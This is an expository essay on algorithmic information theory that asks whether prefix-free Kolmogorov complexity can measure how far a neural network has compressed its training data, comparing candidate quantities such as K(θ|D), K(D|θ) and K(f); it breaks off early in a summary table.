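# Can prefix-free Kolmogorov complexity measure how much a neural network has compressed its training data?

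## Prefix-free Kolmogorov complexity and the limits of compression

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin proposed the idea independently between 1964 and 1966, and it became the central quantity of algorithmic information theory. It measures the information in a single object, such as a file, without assuming anything about the probability distribution the object came from. It therefore seems like the right way to measure how much a neural network has compressed its training data.

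A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples, such as labelled photographs, to adjust the weights so that the loss, a penalty for bad predictions, goes down. A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising, by generalising, or, as most networks do, by some of both. It memorises to the extent that it holds information about particular training examples beyond what the process that generated them implies. It generalises if it predicts well on new examples from the same source. Regularities in data make it possible to compress them, which means describing them more briefly. For example, someone who wants to send a friend the products of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 can send a table with a million entries or a single page on long multiplication, which is shorter and also covers larger numbers.

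Many researchers therefore treat learning as a search for short descriptions. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved a formal version of this idea for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. In such networks, the smallest weight norm (roughly, the total size of the weights) needed to compute a function grows at the same rate as the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity. The theorem concerns the weights with the smallest norm, which training may not find.

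### Programs that mark their own end

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so we have to fix the computer first. The usual choice is a universal machine U, which can imitate every other machine when given the right instructions. Programs for U are strings of bits and must be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can tell from the bits it has already read that the program is over. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, models this with a reading head that moves along the program in one direction and must stop exactly on the last bit. No valid program can therefore be the beginning, or prefix, of another, because the machine would already have stopped at the end of the shorter one. This is why the measure is called prefix-free complexity.

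Write |p| for the length of a program p in bits. Then

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U, given p, prints x and halts;

K(x|y) = the smallest |p| such that U, given p and also the string y, prints x and halts.

A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because "print a zero a million times" is a short instruction in any reasonable language. The conditional version, K(x|y), is a small constant when y is x and close to K(x) when y is unrelated to x.

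An older variant, plain complexity, does not require programs to mark their own end. The blank after a program's last bit then acts as a third symbol alongside 0 and 1, showing where the program ends without adding to its bit count. For strings of n bits, the two versions differ by at most a constant multiple of log n (all logarithms here are to base 2), but several of the results below hold cleanly only for the prefix-free version.

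Most of them rest on the Kraft inequality. For any set of strings in which none is a prefix of another, the sum of 2^−|p| over all strings p in the set is at most 1. To prove this, we can assign to each string p the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with p. This interval has length 2^−|p|. Two such intervals overlap only if one string is a prefix of the other, so here they are disjoint. Since they all lie between 0 and 1, their total length is at most 1. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use up 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so adding a fifth codeword would break the prefix property. Conversely, if a list of lengths satisfies the inequality, one can lay intervals of the matching sizes side by side, shortest codeword first, and read off a prefix code with those lengths.

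A prefix-free code that gives short codewords to some strings must therefore give longer ones to others. Applied to shortest programs, the inequality implies that the values 2^−K(x) sum to at most 1 over all strings x, so they can serve as prior probabilities in the guarantees on test error discussed later.

### The choice of machine

K depends on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant C such that K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most C bits for every string. Prepending an interpreter for V, written for U, to the shortest V-program for x gives a U-program for x. This program is longer than the V-program by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov expected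 reasonable machines to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* almost without ambiguity.

However, the theorem puts no limit on C, and unreasonable machines are easy to build. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do it by copying an existing universal machine but reserving one very short program for a chosen string. Suppose the string is a training set D of a billion bits. Let the machine V print D and halt if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise run the remaining bits as a program for U. V is universal and its programs are self-delimiting. On V, D has a complexity of one bit, and every other string has a complexity at most one bit higher than on U. The invariance theorem still holds because an interpreter for V written for U has to encode D, which makes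 C about as large as the complexity of D on U.

One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the description language. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that if one fixes two machines and then considers longer and longer strings, the two complexities per bit converge, but if one fixes the string first, the gap between machines "can be literally anything". The second case applies to a training set, which is a fixed, finite string. Sterkenburg concludes that simplicity is relative to a description language in exactly the way that high probability is relative to a distribution. The problem is worse for short strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that some sequences are so short that the constant decides which of them counts as simple.

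Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept the premise and observe that any prior distribution can pass for a preference for simplicity, because one can always construct a code that assigns the shortest codewords to the most probable strings. They respond by giving up on absolute simplicity and asking how accessible a piece of information is to a particular observer. They equip the universal machine with an oracle, a tape q that holds everything the observer can already look up, and call the pair an information vantage point. They illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. A reader with no resources needs the whole text, a reader with decompression software needs only the compressed file, and a reader who owns a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

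They then prove a theorem about prediction. Let M^q be the predictor that mixes all programs with access to q and gives short programs more weight, let μ_p be any rival predictor with code p, and let L be the total log loss on a sequence x, in bits. Then

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ (information about x that p contains and q lacks) + a constant,

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. A rival can beat the universal predictor by a wide margin only if somebody has written information about x into its code. This is a fair diagnosis of the rigged machine V, whose whole advantage consists of a billion bits about D that its builder put there.

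The reply only partly defends Kolmogorov complexity as a measuring instrument. It replaces the question of which language to use with the question of what the observer already had, which is easier to answer honestly but still needs an answer. If q contains the training set, the complexity of the training set is close to zero again. If q contains a pretrained network, which Ebtekar and colleagues allow, the figure changes once more. Their predictor also requires unlimited computing time, and they leave time limits to others. Musat calls language dependence the main limitation of the theory and cites the vantage point as a possible solution, which seems about right. For present purposes, it is enough to fix the machine before seeing the data, state what one supplies as y in K(x|y), and disregard differences that a change of ordinary programming language could produce.

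### How few strings compress

By the counting bound, at most a fraction 2^−c of all n-bit strings have a program at least c bits shorter than the string. This holds on every machine, rigged or not.

For the proof, let N be the number of n-bit strings with K(x) ≤ n − c. Each of them has its own shortest program, because a program prints only one string. Each of these programs has at most n − c bits and therefore contributes at least 2^−(n−c) to the Kraft sum. Since the sum cannot exceed 1, N is at most 2^(n−c). There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the fraction with K(x) ≤ n − c is at most 2^(n−c)/2^n = 2^−c.

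When n = 1,000 and c = 20, at most 2^980 of the 2^1,000 strings have a program of 980 bits or fewer, so at most one string in 1,048,576 can be compressed by two per cent or more. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats the shortfall n − K(x) as a test statistic. Someone who finds a program 20 bits shorter than a 1,000-bit string can reject the hypothesis that fair coin flips produced the string, at a significance level of about one in a million.

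The bound also applies to the rigged machine V, which favours D but can favour only a few strings, because V too must satisfy the Kraft inequality. If somebody fixes the machine before flipping the coins, the chance that it favours the outcome by 20 bits is still below one in a million. Language dependence is therefore a serious problem for a single string that existed before the machine, such as a set of photographs, but hardly a problem for labels that an experimenter draws at random.

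In the other direction, no string is much more complex than its own length. For every string x of n bits,

K(x) ≤ n + K(n) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x or n. The program that achieves this has three pieces: a fixed set of instructions, the shortest program for the number n, and the string x written out in full. The machine runs the middle piece, learns that n bits are still to come, copies them and stops. The term K(n) pays for the self-delimiting form, as the machine would otherwise not know where x ends. It is small. A standard code described by Bédard writes the number 1,000 in 16 bits, so every 1,000-bit string has a program of at most 1,016 bits plus the fixed instructions. A plain program gets by without K(n), since the blank at the end does the same work for nothing.

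### Random sequences

For infinite sequences, incompressibility coincides with statistical randomness. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf proposed calling a sequence random if it passes every statistical test that a computer can carry out. Each test is a program that lists a set of finite bit strings for each level k. A sequence of fair coin flips has a chance of at most 2^−k of beginning with one of the strings listed at level k. A sequence fails the test if, at every level, it begins with one of the listed strings. By the Levin–Schnorr theorem, an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have a complexity K of at least n − c.

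*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the proof, which uses the Kraft inequality once in each direction. Suppose first that a sequence has, for every c, some beginning u with K(u) < |u| − c. For a given c, a computer can list all such strings u by running all programs in parallel and recording the outputs of those that halt. Each u has probability 2^−|u|, which is less than 2^−c times 2^−K(u). By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities sum to less than 2^−c, so the list is a valid test, and the sequence fails it. Conversely, suppose that a sequence fails some test. The beginnings that the test lists at level 2c have total probability at most 2^−2c. If each such string u is assigned a codeword of |u| − c bits, these codewords add at most 2^−c to the Kraft sum. The total over c = 1, 2, 3 and so on is at most 1, so a prefix code with these lengths exists, and it shortens some beginnings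 of the sequence by arbitrarily many bits.

With plain complexity the theorem fails, because no sequence would count as random. The first k bits of any infinite sequence, with a 1 put in front, are the binary form of a number m between 2^k and 2^(k+1). Let b be the next m bits of the sequence. A plain program made of fixed instructions followed by b can print the first k + m bits. It measures the length of b, which is m, converts m back into the first k bits, and prints those in front of b. The program has about m bits and prints k + m, a saving of k bits, or roughly the logarithm of the length. This works for every k, so the savings grow without limit along every sequence. Mathematicians call this behavior complexity oscillations, and according to *Randomness*, even for the most complex sequences the plain complexity of the first n bits falls below n − log n infinitely often. A self-delimiting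 program can't save bits this way, because it would also have to specify where b ends, which would use up the bits saved.

Claus-Peter Schnorr and Leonid Levin first proved theorems of this type with a related measure, monotone complexity. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) relates that Chaitin later used prefix complexity to define randomness and credited Schnorr, in a private communication, with the proof that this definition agreed with Martin-Löf's.

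### Why nobody can compute K

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. If one existed, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, starting with the shortest, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first string of complexity above m. This second program consists of the first one, some fixed instructions for the search, and the number m, which takes at most 2 log m + 1 bits in self-delimiting form. If the first program and the search instructions take 10,000 bits together and m is 20,000, then m takes 29 bits and the whole program has 10,029 bits. But it prints a string that has no program of 20,000 bits or fewer, which is a contradiction. The same argument works however long the fixed parts are, because m grows faster than its logarithm, so we can always choose an m larger than the program's length.

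The argument is a computational form of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can describe in twenty syllables" describes that number in fewer than twenty. The paradox disappears in the computational form because the phrase "the first string of complexity above m" identifies a string without giving a procedure for finding it.

One can approximate K(x) from above by running the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, while keeping track of the shortest program found so far that halts with x as its output. The length of that program eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can know when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may later halt and print x. Everyday compression software also gives upper bounds, with far less computation, because a compressed file together with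 its decompressor is a program that prints the original.

Lower bounds, however, cannot be proved beyond a certain size, even for individual strings. This follows from Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. For any formal theory that proves only true statements, such as standard set theory, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any particular x, although the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. L is roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the theory's theorems. The proof uses a program that searches all proofs in the theory until it finds one of a statement of the form "K(x) > L", and then prints that x. This program is only slightly longer than the description of the theory, so L can be chosen so that the program has at most L bits. If it ever found such a proof, a program of at most L bits would print a string that needs more than L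 bits, which is a contradiction. Bédard illustrates the theorem with a guess that L is 5,000 bits for set theory. The overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above 5,000, but set theory could not prove this for any of them.

Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, and contrast this with the terabytes that the largest AI models encode. Every figure for the complexity of given weights or a given dataset is therefore an upper bound, and nobody will ever be able to prove how far it lies above the true value. If one network compresses to ten megabytes and another to eight, their true complexities might well be in the reverse order, and a better compressor might show this.

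One important exception is a string known to come from coin flips. The counting bound implies that its complexity is almost certainly greater than its length minus 20 bits. Chaitin's theorem does not rule this out, because the claim is probabilistic and is not a proof about the particular string. Experimenters who want training data of known complexity therefore train networks on random labels or random bits.

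### Joint complexity and entropy

The chain rule governs how the complexities of two strings combine. Write x* for the shortest program that prints x. Then

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x*) + O(1).

Up to a constant, the shortest way to describe a pair is to describe one member and then describe the other with the help of the first. The left side is no larger than the right because we can describe the pair by concatenating x* and the shortest program that computes y from x*, then adding fixed instructions for running them in turn. Both programs are self-delimiting, so they need no separator. Plain programs would need one, which is why the plain version of the rule has a logarithmic error. The other direction is harder to prove, and the proof again uses the Kraft inequality. The condition is x* rather than x because x* contains slightly more information. It determines x, and its length is K(x).

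The chain rule implies that K(x) − K(x|y*) and K(y) − K(y|x*) are equal up to a constant. This common value is the algorithmic mutual information of x and y. If x is a dataset and y is a network's weights, it is the number of bits they share.

Shannon entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single string. If outcome x has probability P(x), the entropy H is the average of log 1/P(x) over the outcomes. Bédard gives the example of a race with eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. Identifying the winner by a number from 0 to 7 takes three bits. A prefix code with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 takes two bits on average, which is the entropy, and no prefix code has a shorter average length.

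Since shortest programs also form a prefix code, the average of K(x) over draws from P cannot be below H. Nor can it be far above H if P has a short description. A program can first describe P and then identify x by a codeword of about log 1/P(x) bits, which gives

K(x) ≤ log 1/P(x) + K(P) + O(1),

and, after averaging, an expected complexity between H and H + K(P) + O(1). The inequality appears in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) for a close relative of K, along with the remark that its right side is the length of a description in two parts.

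*On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) concludes from the link with entropy that Kolmogorov complexity is computable on average. This holds for someone who knows the distribution P, which a machine-learning researcher usually does not. If K(P) is large, the average also reveals little about a particular dataset. For coin flips, however, P is known and simple, and entropy, expected complexity and length agree to within a small margin.

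### Code lengths and two-part codes

Probabilities connect programs to neural networks. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) explains that, by the Kraft inequality, every probability distribution P has a corresponding prefix code that uses log 1/P(x) bits for outcome x, apart from rounding. Conversely, if a prefix code uses L(x) bits for x, the values 2^−L(x) add up to at most 1 and so can be treated as probabilities. A predictive model is therefore also a code, and the code length of data under the model is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives them.

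If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, encoding that label takes 0.15 bits. It takes one bit at a probability of one half, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. An untrained network that gives ten classes equal probability needs 3.3 bits per label. The log loss that most classifiers minimise in training is this code length averaged over the examples, so training a classifier shortens the code for the training labels. But the code is shorter only for a receiver who already has the trained network. A network with enough weights can reduce the code length to almost nothing by storing every label in those weights.

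A two-part code charges for both. It first states a model M and then the data with the help of the model, so that the total is

L(M) + log 1/P(x|M),

with L(M) for the number of bits spent on the model. Consider 1,000 tosses of a coin, of which 900 came up heads. Without a model the record takes 1,000 bits. A two-part code can state the number of heads in 10 bits and then encode each toss with a probability of 0.9 for heads, which takes 469 bits, for a total of 479. Had there been 500 heads, the second part would have taken the full 1,000 bits and the first part would have been wasted. Stating the number of heads is in fact slightly extravagant. According to the asymptotic formula that Grünwald and Roos give for well-behaved statistical models, a parameter should cost about half of log n, i.e. five bits here, because 1,000 tosses do not determine the bias of the coin any more precisely than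 that.

Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of model and data. A more detailed model takes more bits to describe, so it is preferred only if it shortens the description of the data by more than that amount. This guards against crude memorisation, in which a model stores examples and saves nothing overall. Later versions of MDL avoid describing the parameters separately. One is the prequential code, which encodes each example with a model trained only on the earlier ones, so the sender never has to transmit any weights.

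MDL adapts Kolmogorov complexity by giving up the search through all programs. Each such code, together with its decoder, is a program that prints the data, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents MDL and practical data compression as methods based, to some extent, on the uncomputable ideal. However, the MDL figure depends on the family of models and on the code for their parameters, and a wasteful code for a network's weights can be many times longer than the true complexity of those weights. K(x) is a single total, so a string with a complexity of a million bits may contain an intricate set of rules, a million coin flips, or some mixture. A two-part code at least separates the bits used for the model from the bits used for the rest, although the model may still contain memorised examples.

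### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Another limit involves computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that expands a short seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Finzi and colleagues describe the generator in JAX, a software library for training neural networks, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose a generator of this type turns a seed of 128 coin flips into a million bits.

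The output looks random by every practical test. Ones and zeros appear about equally often, no pattern recurs more often than expected by chance, and compression software does not shorten the file. This is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on it.

K of the same string is tiny. A program for it needs the generator's code, the seed, and the number of bits to print. If the generator takes 5,000 bits of code (a generous guess for a simple cipher), the total is 5,000 + 128 + 28, or 5,156 bits, about half a per cent of the string's length. Given the generator, the conditional complexity falls to little more than the length of the seed. This is consistent with the counting bound, because the generator has at most 2^128 possible outputs among the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, and those outputs belong to the tiny fraction of strings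 that can be compressed this much.

The short program is hard to find. The obvious method is to try every seed, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years. This difficulty doesn't affect the Kolmogorov complexity, because the definition doesn't limit how long a program can run or how long it takes to find.

A string of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has complexity above 999,980 bits, nearly 200 times that of this string. Yet training a network on a string and then measuring the network is an efficient test, so if the generator is secure, the measurements on the two strings cannot noticeably differ. The later section on pseudorandom data develops this argument into a proof about efficient learners.

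## What it could mean for a network to have compressed its training data

Whether a network has compressed its training data depends on which string we measure and what information we take as given. Let D be the training data, θ the final weights, and A the training code, including the network's architecture and settings such as the number of training steps. Let s be the seed, a short number from which a pseudorandom generator produces the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training is then deterministic, so θ = A(D, s). Derivations below without a named source are original and need little more than the chain rule and the counting bound.

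### Six candidate quantities

K(D) depends only on the dataset, so it is the same for every network and cannot measure how well a particular network has compressed the data. It does set a limit, since no network can share more than K(D) bits of information with D. Much of K(D) may also be irrelevant to the task. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images that take up 1.2 billion bits uncompressed, while their labels take only 166,000 bits. A classifier has to predict the labels and can ignore most of the pixels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, therefore assume that sender and receiver both have the images already, so that only the labels have to be sent. If X is the inputs and Y is the labels, this means replacing K(D) with K(Y|X) and conditioning every other complexity on X as well.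 The arguments below work with either version.

K(θ) is the number of bits needed to reproduce the weights exactly. It limits memorisation, since weights that compress to one megabyte cannot hold two megabytes of training examples. But a large K(θ) may come from memorised examples, an intricate set of rules, or detail that doesn't affect the network's output. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) points out that compressing the weights directly gives poor bounds, because the weights still contain random information from initialisation and training. If a seed generated that randomness, it adds almost nothing to K(θ), but ordinary compression software cannot recover the seed from the weights.

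K(θ|D) is the number of bits needed to specify the weights θ, given the training data D. One might hope it isolates what the network has inferred rather than copied.

K(D|θ) instead measures how much information is still needed to describe the data once the network is known. The total training log loss on D, plus a constant for the decoder, gives an upper bound. A low value shows that the network fits its data. For labels, the value can come close to zero whether the network has stored every label or found a rule that determines them.

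K(D) − K(D|θ) is how much shorter the shortest description of the data becomes when the network is given, and is probably closest to what people mean by compression. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) defines the information shared by a model and a dataset this way. It uses K rather than entropy because entropy is an average over a distribution, and the paper has only one model and one dataset.

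K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function f as the network, whatever weights it uses. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the complexity of any computable function this way. K(f) is at most K(θ) plus a constant for the architecture, and it can be much smaller, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two internal units of a layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not f. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in 1,000! ways, so the order of the units alone could hold 8,529 bits that have no effect on any prediction.

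### Replaying the training run

K(θ|D) turns out to be small for almost any network. Suppose we have D and want to print θ. A program for this can consist of the shortest program for A, the shortest program for s, and fixed instructions to run A on D and s and print the result. Therefore

K(θ|D) ≤ K(A) + K(s) + O(1).

An image classifier with 11 million 32-bit weights takes up 352 million bits. If its training code compresses to 50 kilobytes (400,000 bits) and its random seed is 64 bits, anyone with the training data can reproduce the weights from the code and seed, which together are about 0.1% of the size of the weights.

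Some papers present versions of this argument as stories about two people, Alice and Bob. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026), Alice and Bob start with the same initial model, training algorithm and inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time, each encoded with the current model's predictions, and both update their copies of the model identically after each label. At the end Bob has the trained network, although Alice has sent no weights. Yang and colleagues likewise remark that Bob can "replay the training procedure" once he has decoded the labels. Both papers focus on how many bits it takes to send the labels, whereas the bound above concerns how much more information Bob needs to obtain the weights once he has the labels. He needs none beyond what he and Alice agreed in advance.

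The derivation does not depend on what the network learned. Suppose that in a single run a network has memorised its examples by step 1,000 but does not generalise until step 100,000, roughly as in the grokking experiments discussed later. The replay program can print the weights at either step, given the step number. In self-delimiting form, 1,000 takes 19 bits and 100,000 takes 33, so the bounds on K(θ|D) differ by only 14 bits, although the two networks behave very differently on new examples. The true values lie somewhere below the bounds and may differ by more than 14 bits, but not by more than the length of the code, the seed and the step number. A gap of this size would reflect how easy the run is to describe, not whether the network had memorised anything, so K(θ|D) cannot separate memorisation from generalisation.

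If training starts from a pretrained network, that network is part of A's input, and its complexity has to be added to the bound. It is better to condition on the pretrained network, as Donoway and colleagues do, so that its complexity isn't counted and one measures only what the new data contributed.

The bound also assumes that the same code, data and seed always produce the same weights, but on real hardware they often don't. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, the order of the additions can vary from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Small discrepancies then grow over thousands of training steps. The argument works again if the program is also given a record r of these variations, which adds K(r) to the right-hand side. In the worst case r is as long as the weights, and the bound becomes useless. Researchers can avoid this by running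 the software in a deterministic mode, which usually makes it slower.

A physical source of randomness would have a similar effect. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) notes that ordinary training reshuffles the data in every epoch, or pass through the dataset, so longer training uses more random bits. Each shuffle of 50,000 examples requires about 708,000 bits, which the replay program would have to include if no seed generated them. These bits increase K(θ|D) whether the network memorises or generalises. If one type of run had more hardware noise, that noise would also make K(θ|D) larger for that type.

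If D is not given as an input, the replay program has to include the data as well, so K(θ) ≤ K(D) + K(A) + K(s) + O(1). This explains why, as *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) observes, a model with billions of parameters must be highly compressible if it was trained on only a few data points, even though its weights show no obvious redundancy. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and other games by playing against itself, used no human games, so D is empty and K(θ) is at most the combined length of the rules, the learning algorithm and the seed. Finzi and colleagues consider it clearly wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and they attribute the problem to the unlimited computing time that K allows. A network with a small K(θ) has memorised little, but it may still have learned a lot.

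### What the weights share with the data

The replay bound also fixes the information that θ and D share. As before, let D* be the shortest program that prints D. By the chain rule, the shared information is K(θ) − K(θ|D*) up to a constant. Having D* is at least as good as having D, since one can run it, so K(θ|D*) obeys the same bound as K(θ|D). It follows that

K(θ) − K(A) − K(s) − O(1) ≤ shared information ≤ K(θ) + O(1).

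For a large network trained from a seed, the weights therefore share nearly all of their information with the data. The only other sources are the training code and the seed, which are small by comparison. If K(θ) is only a few hundred thousand bits, the training code A may account for much of it, but we can condition on A, and then only the seed has to be subtracted. If the hardware is noisy, the noise has to be subtracted too.

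By the chain rule, K(D|θ) is K(D) − K(θ) plus at most the length of the code and seed. The exact version again uses the shortest program for θ in place of θ. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, using the plain strings introduces unavoidable logarithmic errors, but for a dataset of a billion bits the logarithm is only about 30. So for a given dataset and deterministic training, K(θ), K(D|θ) and the shared information are nearly the same measurement, because if we knew K(D) and one of them, we could work out the other two.

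That measurement counts every bit the network stores equally, whether the bit belongs to a rule or a memorised example. Morris and colleagues try to tell the two apart by using a reference model to represent the rules. A later section covers this approach.

If the labels are pure noise, there are no rules to separate from memorised detail, so everything the weights share with the labels is memorised. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) proves a Shannon version of this, showing that weights with little information about the noise in the labels cannot fit that noise. In the paper's example, a classifier whose weights retain one bit of information about the label noise per training example gets at least 40.5 per cent of the training labels wrong on average.

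Theorists usually work with the Shannon quantity I(W; Z), the mutual information between weights W and training data Z, averaged over datasets from a fixed source. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) notes that several of the best-established theories of generalisation, including MDL, relate to this quantity and use it to measure memorisation. The case for using it this way is stronger than for the algorithmic version, because a rule that holds in every dataset from the source leads to the same weights each time, so it adds to K(θ) but not to I(W; Z).

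However, if training is deterministic and the weights have finite precision, I(W; Z) equals the entire entropy of the weights, because the training data determine the weights, which is also why replay works. It therefore includes every harmless trace of a particular sample. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) explains that when a network does better on its training data than on test data, its weights must hold some information about the training set, but a network can store significant portions of the training set and still generalise well.

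The quantity has also done poorly in practice. Yang and colleagues report a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which an estimate of it had a correlation of 0.25 with the generalisation gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error. They attribute this to the estimation method, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights, so the low correlations may not be due to the quantity itself.

### The function without the weights

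The replay argument doesn't apply to K(f), because f may omit most of the information that training stored in θ. For example, suppose we build a training set from the million products of pairs of numbers below 1,000, flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to include it. The training set then has a complexity of about a million bits. Nearly all of these bits specify which pairs were included, because a short program can compute the products.

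Suppose one network stores the training products in a table and outputs a blank for every other pair, while another multiplies any pair correctly. We can read off which pairs were in the training set from the first network's function, so its K(f) is almost certainly about a million bits. The second network's function is multiplication, which has a short program, so its K(f) is smaller by a factor of at least several hundred.

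K(θ) might not distinguish the two networks at all. Each training example slightly changes the weights of the multiplying network, and the last digits of those weights may well record which pairs it was trained on, even though no prediction depends on those digits. If so, both networks share about a million bits with the data. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* similarly points out that a network's random initial weights have high complexity, but the function they compute need not. The paper cites evidence that randomly initialised networks tend to compute simple functions.

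The example works because the rule is short. The rules of English, with its vocabulary and irregular verbs, take many more bits, and K(f) gives a single total for the rules and the memorised sentences together. K(f) also depends on what counts as the output. If f returns only the most likely class, it discards nearly all the fine detail of the weights, but if it returns probabilities to many decimal places, it keeps some of that detail. Anyone who uses K(f) has to choose a precision, because the definition doesn't specify one.

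### The problem of subtracting upper bounds

In practice, we can only bound each individual complexity from above, except in the special case of random data, though the argument so far has treated these quantities as known. Compression software gives an upper bound on K(D), the log loss gives one on K(D|θ), and the replay program gives one on K(θ|D). There are several upper bounds on K(θ), and each is also an upper bound on K(f), up to a constant.

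*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes an especially simple way to encode a trained network. A pseudorandom generator draws random weights until a draw fits the training set without error. The seed and the number of draws then identify the network. If a fraction p of all weight settings fit the data, this takes about log 1/p bits. The bound applies to typical networks that fit the data, and an ordinary training run may end at an atypical one.

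Qiu and colleagues construct a bound for networks that generate data, such as language models. A student network produces candidate batches of training data from its own predictions, using a known seed. A teacher network, trained on real data, picks one of the candidates, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher picked, which takes few bits when the two networks make similar predictions. A receiver can replay the student's training from these records without having the teacher. For networks with 100 million weights trained on two billion tokens (word fragments or other units of data), the code came to less than four bits per weight. A prequential code for the training data was longer than the uncompressed network, which takes 32 bits per weight. The new code is a valid description of the student, but not of the teacher. Finding the right candidates would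 take far too long in practice, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code.

The information a network shares with its training data is the difference between K(D) and K(D|θ), and subtracting upper bounds on these two quantities does not give a bound on their difference. Suppose that a compressor reduces a dataset to 1,000 megabytes, or to 700 with the help of a trained network. These sizes are only upper bounds, so the shared information need not be 300 megabytes. K(D) and K(D|θ) might both be 600 megabytes, in which case the network shares nothing with the data, or they might be 1,000 and 100, in which case it shares 900. A better compressor may make the measured difference larger or smaller.

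Several papers estimate a network's complexity by taking the prequential code length of the training data, from which a receiver can recover both the data and the network, and subtracting the code length of the data under the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the result as the description length of the final predictor. Finzi and colleagues use it as one of two estimates and justify it with the chain rule, by which K(θ) is the complexity of the data and network together minus the complexity of the data given the network. They concede that each code length is only an upper bound on its own term, so the difference is not an upper bound on K(θ). They add that even if the difference were correct, the chain rule would guarantee only that some program of that length exists, and the program might take far longer to run than the original training. Qiu and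 colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, call the subtraction a heuristic that provides no valid way to encode or decode the model.

The error can be large. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020), from which Finzi and colleagues took the heuristic, reports that its measure stays close to zero on CIFAR-10 with random labels, although the network fits them with high accuracy. K(θ) must be nearly 166,000 bits or more, because the weights, the images and a short list of the network's mistakes are enough to reconstruct 166,000 bits of random labels. The paper presents its measure as the generalisable information in the network. Zero is a sensible value for that quantity, but it cannot also be the network's description length. The subtraction can even give a negative number, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge cannot be an upper bound on any description length.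 They found this for three of their 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. All three had fitted their training data badly.

More computing time would not solve the problem. If a procedure could approach the shared information from below, applying it to a string x and itself would approach K(x) from below, because a string shares all of its information with itself. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, give the standard proof that any procedure attempting this stalls at some fixed limit. Their main result concerns a ratio of complexities that measures how different two strings are, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that no procedure whose estimates only ever rise, or only ever fall, can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing 1/2, which is never wrong by more than 1/2.

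Random data are the exception, because the counting bound gives the missing lower bound on K(D). If D consists of n coin flips, the shared information almost certainly exceeds n − 20 minus the log loss of D under the network, apart from a constant for the decoder. Morris and colleagues rely on this when they train language models on random strings to measure how much the models can store. Nobody has a comparable lower bound on K(D) for photographs or text.

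### The candidates side by side

In the table, "replay" stands for the program that reruns training from the code and the seed.

| Quantity | What it measures | Available bounds | Could it separate memorisation from generalisation in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K(D) | All information in the data, including noise | Upper bound from any compressor; known almost exactly for coin flips | No, since it is the same for every network |
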